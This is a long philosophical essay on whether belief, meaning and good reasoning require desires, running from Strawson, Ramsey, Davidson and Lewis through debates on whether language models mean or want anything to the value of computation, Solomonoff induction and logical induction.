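Critics of Strawson have mostly argued about whether his creatures really lack dispositions to act. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), discuss a Watcher called Wendy, who is strongly in favour of snow and dislikes rain. If Wendy could imagine things at will and thought that imagining snow would help to bring it on, she would imagine snow. If she thought that imagining rain would bring on rain, she would not imagine it. Döring and Eker conclude that Wendy does have a disposition to act, although nothing could ever trigger it. They still say that she wishes for snow rather than *desires* it, because they think you can't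 desire something when you are sure that nothing you could do would help.

In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) defends Strawson with an ordinary case. Your best friend has written a paper claiming that an unfamiliar substance on a distant planet is water. You want him to be right, so for his sake you want the substance to be water, though there is nothing you would ever do about it. Milligan also endorses Strawson's rule that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Without this rule, a heap of the chemicals in Milligan's body would count as disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone first arranged it into Milligan.

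Making Wendy able to imagine things at will looks a lot like turning her into an agent. Döring and Eker could answer that the heap of chemicals has no leanings for the change to release, while Wendy has a leaning toward snow. That seems to me to describe the difference correctly, but it means we have to know what Wendy favours before we can tell which dispositions she has, so it doesn't help anyone who hoped to explain favouring snow as a disposition to act.

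This leaves open whether the plain forecaster really believes anything. The description of her sounds coherent, but that is weak evidence, because to say that she "expects" rain is already to assume that she has beliefs. Strawson's opponents want to know what makes one of her states an expectation of rain rather than just a state caused by clouds.

### Working out beliefs and desires together

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Frank Ramsey showed why belief and desire are so hard to separate. He considered a walker at a crossroads who takes the road she thinks is probably right, then sees a man some way across the fields who would know, and he asked how far out of her way she would go to ask him.

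Let $p$ be her credence that she is on the right road, $r$ the value to her of arriving at the right place, $w$ the value of arriving at the wrong one, and $f(d)$ the cost of a detour of length $d$. If she walks on, she can expect $pr+(1-p)w$. If she asks, she gets $r-f(d)$. The longest detour she would accept makes these equal, so

$$p = 1-\frac{f(d)}{r-w}$$

If the right place is worth 10 more to her than the wrong one, and the longest detour she would accept is worth −2 to her, her credence is 0.8. If the right place is worth only 4 more, her credence is 0.5 for the same detour. We can infer her confidence from her walking only if we know how much she cares about arriving, and vice versa.

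Ramsey started by looking for a proposition that a person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, but doesn't mind whether she gets tea on heads and coffee on tails or the reverse. Then her credence in heads is 1/2. With that credence fixed, Ramsey could build a scale for her desires and use it to measure her other beliefs.

Donald Davidson added language in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980). He imagines an interpreter who knows which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, but doesn't know what any of her sentences mean. Davidson borrows a version of decision theory from Richard Jeffrey. In it, the desirability of a sentence that is bound to be true is the average of the desirabilities of $s$ and not-$s$, weighted by their probabilities. If we set that average at zero, then

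$$P(s)=\frac{1}{1-D(s)/D(\text{not-}s)}$$

where $D$ stands for desirability. If her preferences put $s$ at 3 and its negation at −1, her credence in $s$ is 1/4. Davidson also shows how the pattern of preferences can reveal which of her words do the work of "not" and "and". The interpreter now knows how strongly she believes a sentence, and how strongly she wants it to be true, before knowing what it says. He can look at the circumstances in which she comes to believe it, and so guess that it's about rain.

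David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, starts from even less. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and nothing else about him in particular, and must work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis lists six principles that a solution should more or less satisfy. One of them, the Rationalization Principle, requires that whatever Karl's body does at a given time should have the highest expected utility, according to the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. Another, the Principle of Charity, requires that he believe and desire roughly what we would in his place, allowing for differences in the evidence he has met and the tastes he has acquired.

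### Is this about belief, or about finding out?

Perhaps action only lets other people measure what someone believes, and something could have beliefs without acting. Similarly, astronomers can work out a planet's mass from the motion of its moon, but the planet would still have a mass if it had no moon.

Ramsey's claim is compatible with that, because he says he is measuring belief as a basis for action and doesn't claim that belief has no other side. Davidson goes further, writing in 1986 that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is "all there is to learn". If so, a speaker can't have beliefs that such an interpreter couldn't discover. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* connects these constraints on an interpreter to Davidson's claim that only creatures in communication with others can think. The Weather Watchers can't communicate,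 so on his view they have no thoughts. But this conclusion depends on the premise about the fully informed interpreter, and Strawson designed his case to make us doubt that premise.

Lewis is harder to answer, because he says he is asking what determines a person's beliefs, desires and meanings ("how do the facts determine these facts?"), not how we find them out. He thinks common sense defines belief, desire and meaning together, so nothing counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires unless it roughly fits common-sense principles. If he is right, anyone with beliefs and desires has, roughly and by definition, an as-if utility function.

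This result is weaker than it looks. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the objection that, on one reading of Lewis, any behaviour would confirm the principles of charity and rationalization. Shah's twitching robot shows how this can happen with rationalization. Elliott defends Lewis's theory in *Radical Misinterpretation*, arguing that many common objections rest on misunderstandings of how it should work. Charity certainly rules out many silly utility functions, such as one that puts a high value on twitching. But it does so by requiring Karl to resemble us, and Lewis presents his principles as a theory of persons. It's much less obvious what a machine with a very different history ought to desire.

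Charity also treats belief and desire differently. In Lewis's improved version, there should be some method of learning that would lead from our evidence to our beliefs, and the same method should lead from Karl's evidence to his. There should also be some set of basic values that would lead from our beliefs to our desires, and the same values should lead from Karl's beliefs to his desires. So Karl's desires depend on his beliefs, while his beliefs depend only on his evidence and how he learns from it.

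Lewis's physical facts about the plain forecaster include everything going on inside her, so we can see which of her states dark clouds strengthen and sunshine weakens, and which states combine to produce others. If a sensible way of learning about the weather fits this pattern, that's a decent reason to call one of her states an expectation of rain. Rationalization adds nothing, because she only ever has one thing she can do, which is trivially her best option whatever she wants. We could ascribe desires to her, but they wouldn't help explain what she does.

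A defender of joint ascription could reply that we are reading her states by analogy with our own, which do guide action. This reply has some force. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis said that he had posed the problem too individualistically, and that his question would have been the right one if Karl were a unique being. Looking at other people helps us interpret a paralysed man, because his belief that it's raining is the sort of state that leads them to fetch umbrellas. But no forecaster has ever acted on such a state, so looking at others of her kind doesn't help us interpret her. Her states can count as beliefs only because of how they relate to evidence. Many people will think that is enough, but someone who uses "belief" for a state that guides action can deny that she has beliefs without contradicting any fact about her.

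Even then, action may not settle everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out W. V. Quine's further claim that there is never a single correct account of what someone means and believes.

### What a speaker means

There is a much stronger case that *meaning* something involves wanting than that believing does. In *Meaning* (1957), Paul Grice compares spots that mean measles with three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. The spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but the rings can mean the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken. The conductor also means something by the rings, while nobody means anything by the spots.

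According to Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to affect a hearer at least partly because the hearer recognises that intention. He gives the example of telling a man about his wife's affair. If you show him a photograph of her with her lover, he will draw his conclusion whatever you intended. If you draw him a picture instead, he will learn nothing about her unless he realises that you are trying to tell him something. So you mean something, in Grice's sense, by the picture, but you needn't by the photograph.

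Lewis also thinks meaning depends partly on desires. Suppose Karl's people shout "Ionlay!" when there is a lion nearby. On Lewis's account, the word has its meaning partly because Karl wants not to shout it unless a lion is present, believes the others want the same, and comes to believe there is a lion when he hears it.

If Grice is right, something without intentions can't mean anything by its words, but the words can still have a meaning. When a station loudspeaker plays a recorded announcement that the train to Cardiff is late, the passengers learn something true from it, although the loudspeaker intends nothing. The sentence gets its meaning from English, and the railway's staff are the ones who mean it.

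But a loudspeaker doesn't understand what comes out of it either, and Grice's theory explains little about a listener who understands a sentence but never speaks. To explain understanding, we need an account of what it is to grasp a meaning.

### Meaning as a place in a web of inferences

Wilfrid Sellars, Gilbert Harman and Robert Brandom explain meaning in terms of reasoning. On theories like theirs, "the bridge is icy" gets its meaning from the claims that support it (there was water on the bridge and then a hard frost) and the claims that follow from it (cars will skid, and the surface isn't dry). Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees something red. The parrot responds to red things as reliably as we do, but it can't infer anything from what it says, and has no idea that red things are coloured.

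This might seem to give the plain forecaster everything she needs, since none of the inferences mentions a want. The details are less simple.

Sellars, in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), describes three kinds of move in a language: from seeing something to making a statement about it, from one statement to another, and from a statement to an action. He also asks what it takes to follow the rules for these moves. To obey a rule in the full sense, you have to understand it and act because of it. But if learning a language meant obeying its rules, you would need another language to understand the rules in, and you could never start. Yet someone who fits the rules only by luck isn't speaking a language.

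Sellars's way out is a case in between, where a pattern explains a creature's behaviour although the creature doesn't have the pattern in mind. His example is the honeybee's dance. Each turn of the dance happens partly because dances with that pattern have helped bees to find nectar, but no bee is trying to get the pattern right. Sellars later described children learning to speak in a similar way. The parents know how people ought to talk, and they correct the child until she talks like that, which she can do before she knows there is any rule. On this account the trainers have the aims and the trainee at first needs none, much as when a model is trained on an objective.

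In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987), Harman says that we use language both to think and to communicate, and he thinks its use in thought is more basic. So unlike Grice, he doesn't explain the content of thoughts by what speakers intend. But he includes perception and action in a concept's role, along with inference. Seeing a certain gleam makes you think that the bridge is icy, and thinking so makes you step carefully. The role of a word like "and" is nearly all inference, but a thinker who never steps anywhere lacks part of the role of "icy". It's hard to say whether that part is essential. The plain forecaster still reacts to frost and draws conclusions from it, and if she couldn't walk, her thoughts about ice wouldn't obviously become thoughts about something else.

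For Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), when you assert something you commit yourself to it, license other people to rely on it, and owe them reasons if they challenge you. Speakers keep score of each other's commitments, and the content of a claim lies in how it changes the score. So only something that can take on a commitment and answer for it can make a claim. That requires a kind of agency, but less obviously desire. One of Brandom's examples is a bank employee who reasons, "I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie." Brandom holds that working at the bank is the reason, and denies that the argument has a hidden premise about wanting to wear a tie. If he is right, even action doesn't always require a want, though most defenders of the joint account would insist that the employee must at least want to keep his job.

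### Hearing "blue"

A small mathematical model shows where utility comes in when someone interprets language. In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, the first paper on what researchers now call the Rational Speech Acts framework. A speaker and a listener see three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". She says "blue", and the listener has to work out which object she means.

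The calculation begins with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. On hearing "blue", he assigns a probability of 1/2 each to the blue square and the blue circle. On hearing "circle", he is certain that the speaker means the blue circle.

Next comes a speaker who wants this literal listener to pick out the right object. Her utility for a word $u$, when she has object $o$ in mind, is

$$U(u,o)=\log L_0(o\mid u)$$

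where $L_0(o\mid u)$ is the probability that the literal listener gives to $o$ after hearing $u$. She isn't a perfect maximiser. She chooses each word with a probability proportional to $e^{U}$, which in this case is just $L_0$ itself. If she has the blue square in mind, "blue" and "square" each score 1/2, so she says "blue" half the time. If she has the blue circle in mind, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1, so she says "blue" only one time in three.

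The real listener now reasons backward from the word to the object. If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, the blue square gets

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/3}=0.6$$

and the blue circle gets 0.4. Put in words, she would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the circle. Frank and Goodman asked people to bet on the objects and found that a model of this kind, which also allowed for how noticeable each object was, predicted their bets very well.

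The explicit utility function in this calculation is the speaker's, though the listener has to consult it. Suppose he learns that she prefers the *least* informative word that is still true. Reversing the sign of $U$ for the true words makes her say "blue" of the circle two times in three, so on hearing "blue" the listener now gives the square a probability of about 0.43 and the circle about 0.57. His conclusion has changed because his opinion of her goals has changed. He has acquired no goal of his own, just as the system that predicted Anna's walk upstream acquired no wish to cross the river.

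Someone who understands language well needs to represent goals, because speakers have them. Goals matter more here than shapes and colours, since a listener can't understand irony or tact without considering what the speaker wants. But this only shows that a listener needs beliefs about wants, not that the listener must want anything.

### Do language models mean anything by their words?

Philosophers and computer scientists have now repeated most of this argument about language models. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller began one large part of it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to express, which is close to Grice's account. They argue that a system can't learn this relation from text alone.

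In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus on the sea floor taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it's very good at spotting patterns. One day it cuts the cable and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. It does well with small talk. Then the remaining islander reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

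This has turned out to be a poor forecast about language models, because chat assistants give sensible answers to that sort of request, though their training text has far more about bears in it than two islanders would ever telegraph. The conceptual point is harder to test. If meaning requires a communicative intent by definition, even a helpful answer doesn't show that the octopus means anything by it. But the definition leaves open whether the octopus understands what the islander said.

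In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill adopt the inferential-role view. They argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because the models' internal states relate to one another in many of the ways that make up a concept's role. They conclude that we have to examine those relations to find out whether a model has meanings, and can't tell from its architecture, training data or training objective. This seems right, and it means that "it only predicts the next word" is no objection by itself. But their version of the theory is thinner, because it omits the steps into action that Harman and Sellars include.

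In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen respond to the worry that a model's words have no connection to the world. People can talk about the mathematician Peano even when most of what they believe about him is false, because their use of his name goes back through other speakers to him. The text a model learns from has the same sort of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's use of the name may also refer to Peano, which wouldn't require the model to want anything.

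New names are harder to explain. In their 2024 paper "Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?", Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald first defend the idea that a model only passes on meanings that people put into its training text. They then consider a model that makes up a name for a new thing and goes on to use it. No earlier writer can have supplied that name's reference. One explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions of its own. Lederman and Mahowald point out that some philosophers will readily accept this, because they credit a system with such states whenever doing so explains its behaviour well. But Lederman and Mahowald also stress that having attitudes in this sense requires very little of a system, since very simple creatures could have them.

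*Going Whole Hog* (2025), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, repeats almost all of the joint-ascription argument. It starts from the observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions. Cappelen and Dever argue that answering a question implies knowing things, and that knowledge implies belief. Actions imply intentions, and further steps of this kind lead them to conclude that the model has desires too. Whether this works depends largely on the first step. A base model that continues a page of quiz questions produces the correct answers, but so does the back of the quiz book, and it's not clear that either is *answering* in the sense that implies intentions. Cappelen and Dever think that chatbots literally answer questions and make suggestions. Someone who thinks that a model only estimates what comes next will describe the same output in terms that don't imply knowledge or intentions.

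Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that language models have robust internal representations by the standards of several theories of representation. They hold that beliefs and desires in the everyday sense also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have these inconclusive. A model with the representations but not the dispositions would be something like the plain forecaster.

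### When does training give a system goals?

So far "language model" has covered systems trained in very different ways. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained only by supervised learning aren't. In supervised learning, a system learns to give a better output for each input, taken by itself. Base models learn in roughly this way. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs can affect its next inputs, and training favours outputs for what they lead to later.

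This criterion is useful, and applying it doesn't require looking inside the system. For the same reason, meeting it doesn't show that the system stores a goal. The maze program that Hubinger and colleagues imagined would be an agent on Butlin's account, whether it had learned to head for doors or for red things.

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, puts even more weight on learning. It identifies a desire with the use of a representation to drive reward-based learning. On this theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires if it learned in the right way. Whether a language model has desires would then depend on where the reward comes from. When a separate program checks the answer and changes the model's parameters, the representation that drives the learning seems to belong to the checker. A system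 that judged its own progress and learned from its judgments would fit Schroeder's description better.

### A Valentine's Day party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make the most direct case that some AI systems want things. Their argument is about *language agents*, programs that surround a language model with a memory and a routine for making plans, rather than language models by themselves. Their main example is a group of about 25 characters that researchers built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character has a text file with its backstory, its goals and a running record of what it has observed. A program picks out the important memories and gives them to the model, GPT-3.5, which writes a plan for the day that determines what the character does.

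According to her file, one character wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited people around town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check this against the main theories of belief and desire. If desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, she desires the party. On another view, close to Daniel Dennett's, she desires it if crediting her with that desire is the best way to make sense of her behaviour, and it is. Other philosophers require an internal representation with the right content and the right effects. She has one, a sentence in a text file, and changing it would change what she does. She might lack the desire only on theories that tie desire to conscious experience or to the particular way human minds work.

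This meets the test from the river example, because the system uses its representation of the goal to select its own actions. But while the whole system can have the goal, the language model inside it treats the goal as a fact about a character. The model reads that the character desires a party and writes what such a character would plan, as it might in a story, and the surrounding program carries out the plan. The file also doesn't contain a utility function. It doesn't record how good a party would be compared with a quiet evening, and the model fills in any such comparison as it goes along.

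Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer that language agents may have *wellbeing*, meaning that things can go well or badly for them in a way that matters morally. According to one leading theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. If the character really wants her party, it's good for her when the guests turn up.

On this view, too many dispositions may count as wants. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though not to hear anything. Few people would say that each radio he turns on makes his life better. Chris Heathwood therefore holds that only "genuine attraction" to something counts toward wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the man might differ from the party planner in how his disposition arises. His urge bypasses his ordinary reasoning, whereas she works out what to do from her basic goals.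 But a chess program also works out its moves from a goal, and hardly anyone thinks it's better off when it wins.

On objective-list theories of wellbeing, certain things are good for you whether or not you want them, and the usual lists include knowledge and the exercise of reason. If machines can have those goods, then even the plain forecaster, which has no preferences about the weather, might have a life that goes well. Wellbeing is harder for machines to have if it consists in pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents probably have no pleasure if it is a distinctive feeling, but that a modest change of design might be enough to give them pleasure if it consists in having the right attitude toward your own states.

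They argue that uncertainty about whether such systems have wellbeing should make us reconsider how we treat them, but they don't claim to have proved that any machine has it. James Fanciullo replied in *Are Current AI Systems Capable of Well-Being?* (2025) that the leading versions of all three kinds of theory don't imply that current systems have it. Whether the agents in Smallville have desires depends more on the details of a theory than on its general idea. They do if any state that steers behaviour counts as a desire, but someone who thinks desire requires attraction in a richer sense can deny that they do while accepting every fact about how the party came together.

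## Does deciding what to think about next require values?

The plain forecaster never decides what to think about, because her thoughts come to her on their own. A machine with limited time must reach the useful thoughts before time runs out, and useless thoughts far outnumber useful ones. So the first position's original argument, that choosing the next step requires some standard of what is better, is stronger than the arguments from money pumps or from the meaning of "belief".

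### Everything that follows from two sentences

The earlier premises "the bridge is icy" and "icy bridges are closed" imply that the bridge is closed. They also imply that the bridge is icy or Cardiff is in Peru, that the bridge is icy or Cardiff is in Chile, and so on without end. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, gives the everyday example of passing someone walking a cute dog, which puts you in a position to know that this person wasn't walking a peacock, a polar bear, an earthworm or a glass of orange juice. Harman (1986) argued that we shouldn't try to believe everything that follows from what we believe, because these endless implications would fill our minds with trivia.

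A system can reason without being given a question by applying all its rules to all its statements, then applying them again to the results. If it stores 1,000 facts and one of its rules joins any two statements with "and", that rule alone produces 499,500 new statements in the first round and about 125 billion in the second. "The bridge is closed" will turn up somewhere, but nothing marks it as worth attention.

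Working backward from a question takes far less computation. To find out whether the bridge is closed, the system looks for a rule that ends in "closed" and finds the one about icy bridges. It then looks for "the bridge is icy", which is already among its facts, so it finishes in two steps. The Logic Theorist searched for proofs in much the same way.

The backward procedure does better because it has a question to answer. If it had several questions, or several ways to pursue one, it would need a way to compare them. The obvious way is by how much each possible thought would help, which seems to mean how much it would help the system achieve its goals.

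### What a moment's thought is worth

This argument has a mathematical form. In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out what a piece of information is worth to someone about to make a decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces how others applied the idea to thinking. In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed using it to control a chess program's search, and around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned it into a general theory, which they tried out on the board game Othello. The theory's central quantity is the *value of computation*, the expected improvement in a decision from further thinking, minus what is lost by doing that thinking.

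Suppose a system has to announce whether a bridge is open. It gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its credence that the bridge is open is 0.6. If it answers now, it should say "open" and expect 0.6. A check that settled the matter would guarantee the right answer, worth 1. If $U_i$ is the utility of giving answer $i$ and $c$ is the cost of the check, then

$$\text{value}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big]-\max_i \mathbb{E}[U_i]-c = 1-0.6-c = 0.4-c$$

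So the check is worth making if it costs less than 0.4. By the same rule, the system stops computing and acts once no further computation has a positive value (*Learning to select computations*, 2017). Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. Here, that average is at most eight steps if each costs 0.05. A single run can take much longer, and can even cost more than the decision was worth, because the evidence may keep favoring one option and then the other.

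The value of checking depends on the payoffs as well as the credence. The system in the earlier example gets 1 for crossing by the near bridge, 0.8 for crossing upstream and 0 for ending up at a barrier. With a credence of 0.6 that the near bridge is open, it goes upstream and gets 0.8. If it could check first, it would expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, so the check is worth 0.12 before subtracting the time and effort it takes. If both crossings had the same payoff, the check would be worth nothing.

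Hay and colleagues give a more surprising example, adapted here to routes. Route A is worth either 1.5 or −1.5, and route B either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. Route C has a known value. If C is worth 0, checking A improves the expected result by 0.25, because half the time A turns out better than B's average of 1. Checking B alone gains nothing, because the traveller would take B whatever she found. If C is worth 1 instead, checking A is still worth 0.25, but checking B is worth 0.375, because the traveller can take C if B turns out to be worth only 0.25. Raising C's value therefore makes B the better route to check, even though A and B are the same as before.

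This is a good argument. In these examples, the right next thought changes with the payoffs while the system's credences stay the same, so no rule based only on credences could get every case right. To think about whatever would help you most, a system needs information about what is good for you.

It doesn't follow that a reasoner has to calculate what each thought is worth. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) repeats Russell and Wefald's own warning that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. Requiring the calculation would also create a regress, because the calculation is itself thinking. A system that had to do it before every step would have to do it before the calculation too, and would never begin. So every finite reasoner takes some steps without first calculating their value.

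Programmers therefore use shortcuts, such as a "myopic" rule that assumes there will be at most one more computation. Hay and colleagues point out that this rule tends to stop too early. Suppose a clue would move the credence that a bridge is open from 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.5, with equal chances. In both cases "open" would still be at least as good an answer as "closed", so the clue has no value under the myopic rule. But if the credence fell to 0.5, another clue could easily change the answer.

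### Curiosity about the grass

Perhaps a system could do without payoffs and think about whatever it is most unsure of. Information theory supplies a measure. If a system's credence in something is $p$, then a check that settles the matter gives it an expected

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This number is 0 when the system is already certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is 0.5. The formula contains only credences, so it ranks questions without a utility function.

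Most of us would not want this ranking. At a credence of 0.6, the question of whether the bridge is open is worth 0.97 bits. The question of whether the river bank has an even number of blades of grass is worth a full bit, because the system's credence is 0.5. So a purely curious system will count the grass first. Dividing by the time each check takes would rule out the grass, but the system would still choose to check whether a coin under a cup by the road is heads or tails, since looking takes a second and yields a full bit.

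The question that matters most can be one whose answer is almost certain. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the ice on a pond will hold her. Crossing is worth 1 if the ice holds and −1,000 if it doesn't, and staying on the bank is worth 0. Without a check she stays put, because crossing has an expected utility of about −9. With a reliable check she could cross 99 times in 100, so the check is worth 0.99, more than twice as much as the check on the bridge, even though it removes only 0.08 bits of uncertainty.

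Pointless checks, such as counting blades of grass, are a problem only for a system that has no particular question. Given a question, the system can rank checks by how much each is expected to reveal about the answer. If the question is whether the bridge is open, counting the grass has an expected yield of 0 bits, and reading the sign on the approach road has an expected yield of 0.97 bits. This ranking doesn't require payoffs, but uncertainty can't give the system a reason to ask about the bridge in the first place.

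A system that uses the number of bits only to pick checks doesn't prefer an open bridge to a closed one, even though someone could call that number a utility function, as with the Brier score. If the system also used the number to choose what to do in the world, it might toss coins indefinitely, because each toss creates a new question worth one bit.

### Other sources of the next step

The question can also come from outside. A program that tries to prove or refute whatever statement its user types in doesn't need a preference about which statement it gets. The user chose the statement because it mattered to them, so the system made up of the user and the program still has values. For example, if you keep asking a program which action would earn you the most money and then do whatever it answers, you and the program together are pursuing money.

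A system that is given a question still has to choose which steps to take toward an answer. Working backward from a hard theorem can produce thousands of subproblems. But how likely each one is to lead to a proof is a factual matter, and the system can have credences about it. It could always work on the subproblem with the best chance of success per second. That would give it a goal, but only the thin kind that the Logic Theorist had.

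Another way to avoid weighing thoughts is to take them in a fixed order. Most older game-playing programs do this, as Hay and colleagues note. They explore lines of play in a set sequence down to a set depth, skipping branches that can't affect the result. They often waste effort on hopeless or predictable lines, but they can play well on a fast enough computer. (Such a program does score positions in order to choose its moves. The point is that it doesn't weigh up which line to examine next.)

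The next step can also come from habit. A strong chess player thinks of a few promising moves before starting to weigh them. *Learning to select computations* treats this as something a machine can learn. The system's beliefs are the state, its possible computations are the actions, each computation carries a penalty, and the reward comes from the final decision. That reward is a training objective, so a habit trained on it could propose good steps without containing any record of why they are good. Rewards shape the written reasoning of language models in a similar way, and the proposed Scientist AI would also rely on a trained component to propose explanations.

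This reply seems to be the best, because it explains how a reasoner can be quick and selective without weighing anything. But a habit reflects the priorities of its training. A system that practised on quizzes where every right answer earned 1 point may give the pond no more thought than a quiz question. To treat the two differently, it needs information about what is at stake, even if only as a fact about the person who asked.

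### A predictor that considers everything at once

Two mathematical theories describe ideal reasoners with no preferences about the world. The older is Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964. A record of the bridge, for example, might have a 1 for each morning it is closed and a 0 for each morning it is open. The predictor only has to give a probability for the next digit.

It does this by mixing hypotheses. Suppose there are three. The first, with a starting weight of 1/2, is that each morning is like the toss of a fair coin. The other two, each with a starting weight of 1/4, are that the bridge is always closed and that it alternates, starting with closed. Now the bridge is closed for four mornings in a row. That run has a probability of 1/16 under the coin hypothesis, 1 under "always closed" and 0 under "alternates". Multiplying by the starting weights gives 1/32, 1/4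 and 0. As shares of the total, that is 1/9 for the coin and 8/9 for "always closed". The predicted probability that the bridge will be closed tomorrow is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 0.94.

Solomonoff's predictor does the same with every hypothesis that a computer could in principle calculate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes this class as including essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that such a mixture is never much worse than any of its ingredients. If hypothesis $i$ starts with weight $w_i$, and $L$ is the total logarithmic penalty (the one engineers use to train language models), then on any sequence at all

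$$L_{\text{mixture}}-L_i\le-\log_2 w_i$$

In the example, the mixture can never fall more than 2 bits behind "always closed", however long the record gets.

Nothing in this calculation treats an open bridge as better than a closed one. The weights are assumptions about what the world is probably like. Many versions of the theory give more weight to shorter programs, but someone can think a simple world more likely without liking it more. Sterkenburg also argues that the proof doesn't depend on favoring simplicity. The predictor is reliable because every hypothesis gets *some* weight, and it isn't clear what a preference for simple ones adds.

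So prediction by itself doesn't require preferences. But the predictor avoids having to choose what to think about next only because it considers everything. Sterkenburg presents an argument going back to Hilary Putnam that no computer program could do this. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. We could write a second program that runs the first before each digit and outputs whichever digit the first rated no more likely than the other. The second program's output is a computable sequence, but the first program never learns to predict it.

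Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin found a way to include programs that may never finish, which brings the mixture closer to being computable, though it still isn't. A computer can produce a series of approximations that converge to the mixture's predictions, but no one can tell how good the current approximation is, and the next may be worse. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, admires the theory but concludes that it "cannot be used in practice".

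Sterkenburg points out that to predict tomorrow with such a predictor, you would have to stop improving the approximation at some point tonight. If you use a computable rule to decide when to stop, the resulting predictor no longer learns every computable sequence. So anyone who tries to build something like the ideal predictor has to choose when to stop thinking, a choice the ideal leaves out.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises a related problem. The starting weights depend on which programming language expresses the hypotheses. Defenders of the theory reply that the differences disappear in the long run, and they answer the objection that the predictor is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. The two replies are incompatible, because no computable approximation has the long-run behaviour that makes the differences disappear.

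### A market in theorems

Solomonoff's predictor deals with uncertainty about what will happen. There is also uncertainty about what follows from what you already know. You can't tell offhand whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although the definition of π settles it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt, because it requires you to be at least as confident in a statement as in anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

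*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that handles uncertainty about mathematics sensibly. Each day it receives a batch of proved theorems from a slow theorem-proving process and assigns probabilities to statements that may not yet have a proof. The design imitates a stock market, in which each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. The traders are all the programs that can work out their trades reasonably quickly. Roughly, the reasoner must set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

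Suppose a share in "the digit is a 7" is priced at 30 cents and a share in "the digit is not a 7" at 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting a dollar, without knowing anything about π. If the reasoner kept making mistakes like this, the trader's profits would grow without limit. To prevent that, the algorithm combines the traders' strategies each day and looks for prices at which the combination can make at most a tiny profit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner assigns a probability of about 10% to "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" for large $n$, assuming the digits are hard to predict. It also learns many patterns in mathematics long before the theorem-proving process confirms them.

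The traders are small programs that output orders, and their profits show which ones have found mistakes. Keeping score this way doesn't reintroduce wanting, just as the bets in a Dutch book don't.

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, this algorithm is computable. But Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal", and they prove that no computable formula can predict how long it will take to become confident in a given provable statement. They also say that it doesn't choose what to think about. For example, there is no obvious way to make it concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. They say a good reasoner should be able to target the claims that matter for a decision and use its resources efficiently on them, and they list this as an open problem.

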